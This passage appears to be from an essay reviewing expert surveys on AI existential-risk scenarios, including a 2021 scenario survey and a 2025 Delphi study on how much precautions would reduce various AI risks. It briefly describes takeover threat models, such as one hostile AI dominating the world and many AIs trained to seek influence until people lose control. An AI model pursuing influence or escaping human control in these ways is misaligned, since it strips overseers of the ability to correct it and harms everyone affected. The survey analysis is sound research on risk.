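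### Which scenarios experts consider likely

Expert surveys might help settle which route deserves more effort, but few have covered the routes separately. An early exception was *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), who contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other one, was responsible.

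In the single-AI scenario, one hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two other scenarios resemble the many-AI route. In one, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people lose control once the AIs are capable enough. In the other, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence. The remaining two scenarios are war and deliberate misuse.

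The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The five averages were between 15% and 18%, so the two scenarios with many AIs together averaged at least 30%, compared with at most 18% for the single AI. This is some evidence that these researchers worried more about the many-AI route, but people also tend to give a possibility more total weight when a survey splits it into two options.

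The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter gave the single-AI scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). About 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since entering the field, although some may have come to expect another disaster first.

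The survey is more than six years old and covered only likelihood. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett confirmed in an online discussion that they had not tried to find out what respondents thought about interventions. Likelihood is a poor substitute for tractability because estimates of it already account for the prevention efforts people expect. A researcher might consider a single dominant AI unlikely because they expect governments to spend heavily to prevent one, and consider erosion likely because they expect nobody to try to stop it. That researcher could still think erosion is easier to prevent.

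Many newer surveys collect a single overall figure. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper also reports the answers of an audience at a Harvard event to a similar question, which had a mean of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed slightly, so the two figures mainly show how much such results depend on who answers.

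*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted the lack of data on which scenarios experts find plausible. In its survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments might make experts worry more, or those who already worry might be more likely to study the subject.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sorted experts' published statements into three groups instead of polling them. The first group expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world, the second expects humanity to lose control of it, and the third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the economy or the system of states. The second group includes both people who fear a sudden takeover by one AI and people who fear a gradual handover to many, so counting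 its members would not show which route they thought more likely.

### What experts think precautions would change

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking how easily the risks could be reduced. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The study covered 24 risks, and each of the 272 participants judged severity only for risks within their expertise. Participants estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and the chance if those bodies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it.

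| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

On these figures, experts thought pragmatic efforts could more than halve the danger from competition but would do less about concentrated power. One participant said concentrated power was especially persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it. If that is right, a policy that reduced competition by merging developers might create a problem that is harder to solve than the one it addressed.

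However, the comparison is weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues left the precautions vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and they warn that the largest risks also had the most room to fall. The estimates are uncertain enough that small differences between the reductions may mean nothing. The definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include financial losses above $100 billion, which a society could survive without lasting loss of control.

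None of these categories matches either route, because misaligned AI could mean one system or many, and competition can help a single winner emerge sooner or produce several dangerous rivals. The experts in the study gave most of the responsibility to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI, and several argued for preventing harm at its source. Their views fit central oversight better than the resilience programmes that Kapoor and Jackson want, although a country could pursue both.

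In another survey of experts, reported in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), the vast majority of the 386 respondents wanted institutions to lead a highly coordinated effort to help people and societies cope with AI. But the open question, reproduced in the center's *The Essays*, was about what actions to take "right now to reinforce human and systems resilience", so respondents had little opportunity to say that they would rather spend the money on preventing a dominant AI.

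None of these surveys asked how much the same effort would reduce the risk from each route. A future survey could give every expert the same budget and list of measures, then ask how much those measures would lower the chance of becoming vulnerable and the chance of catastrophe afterwards.
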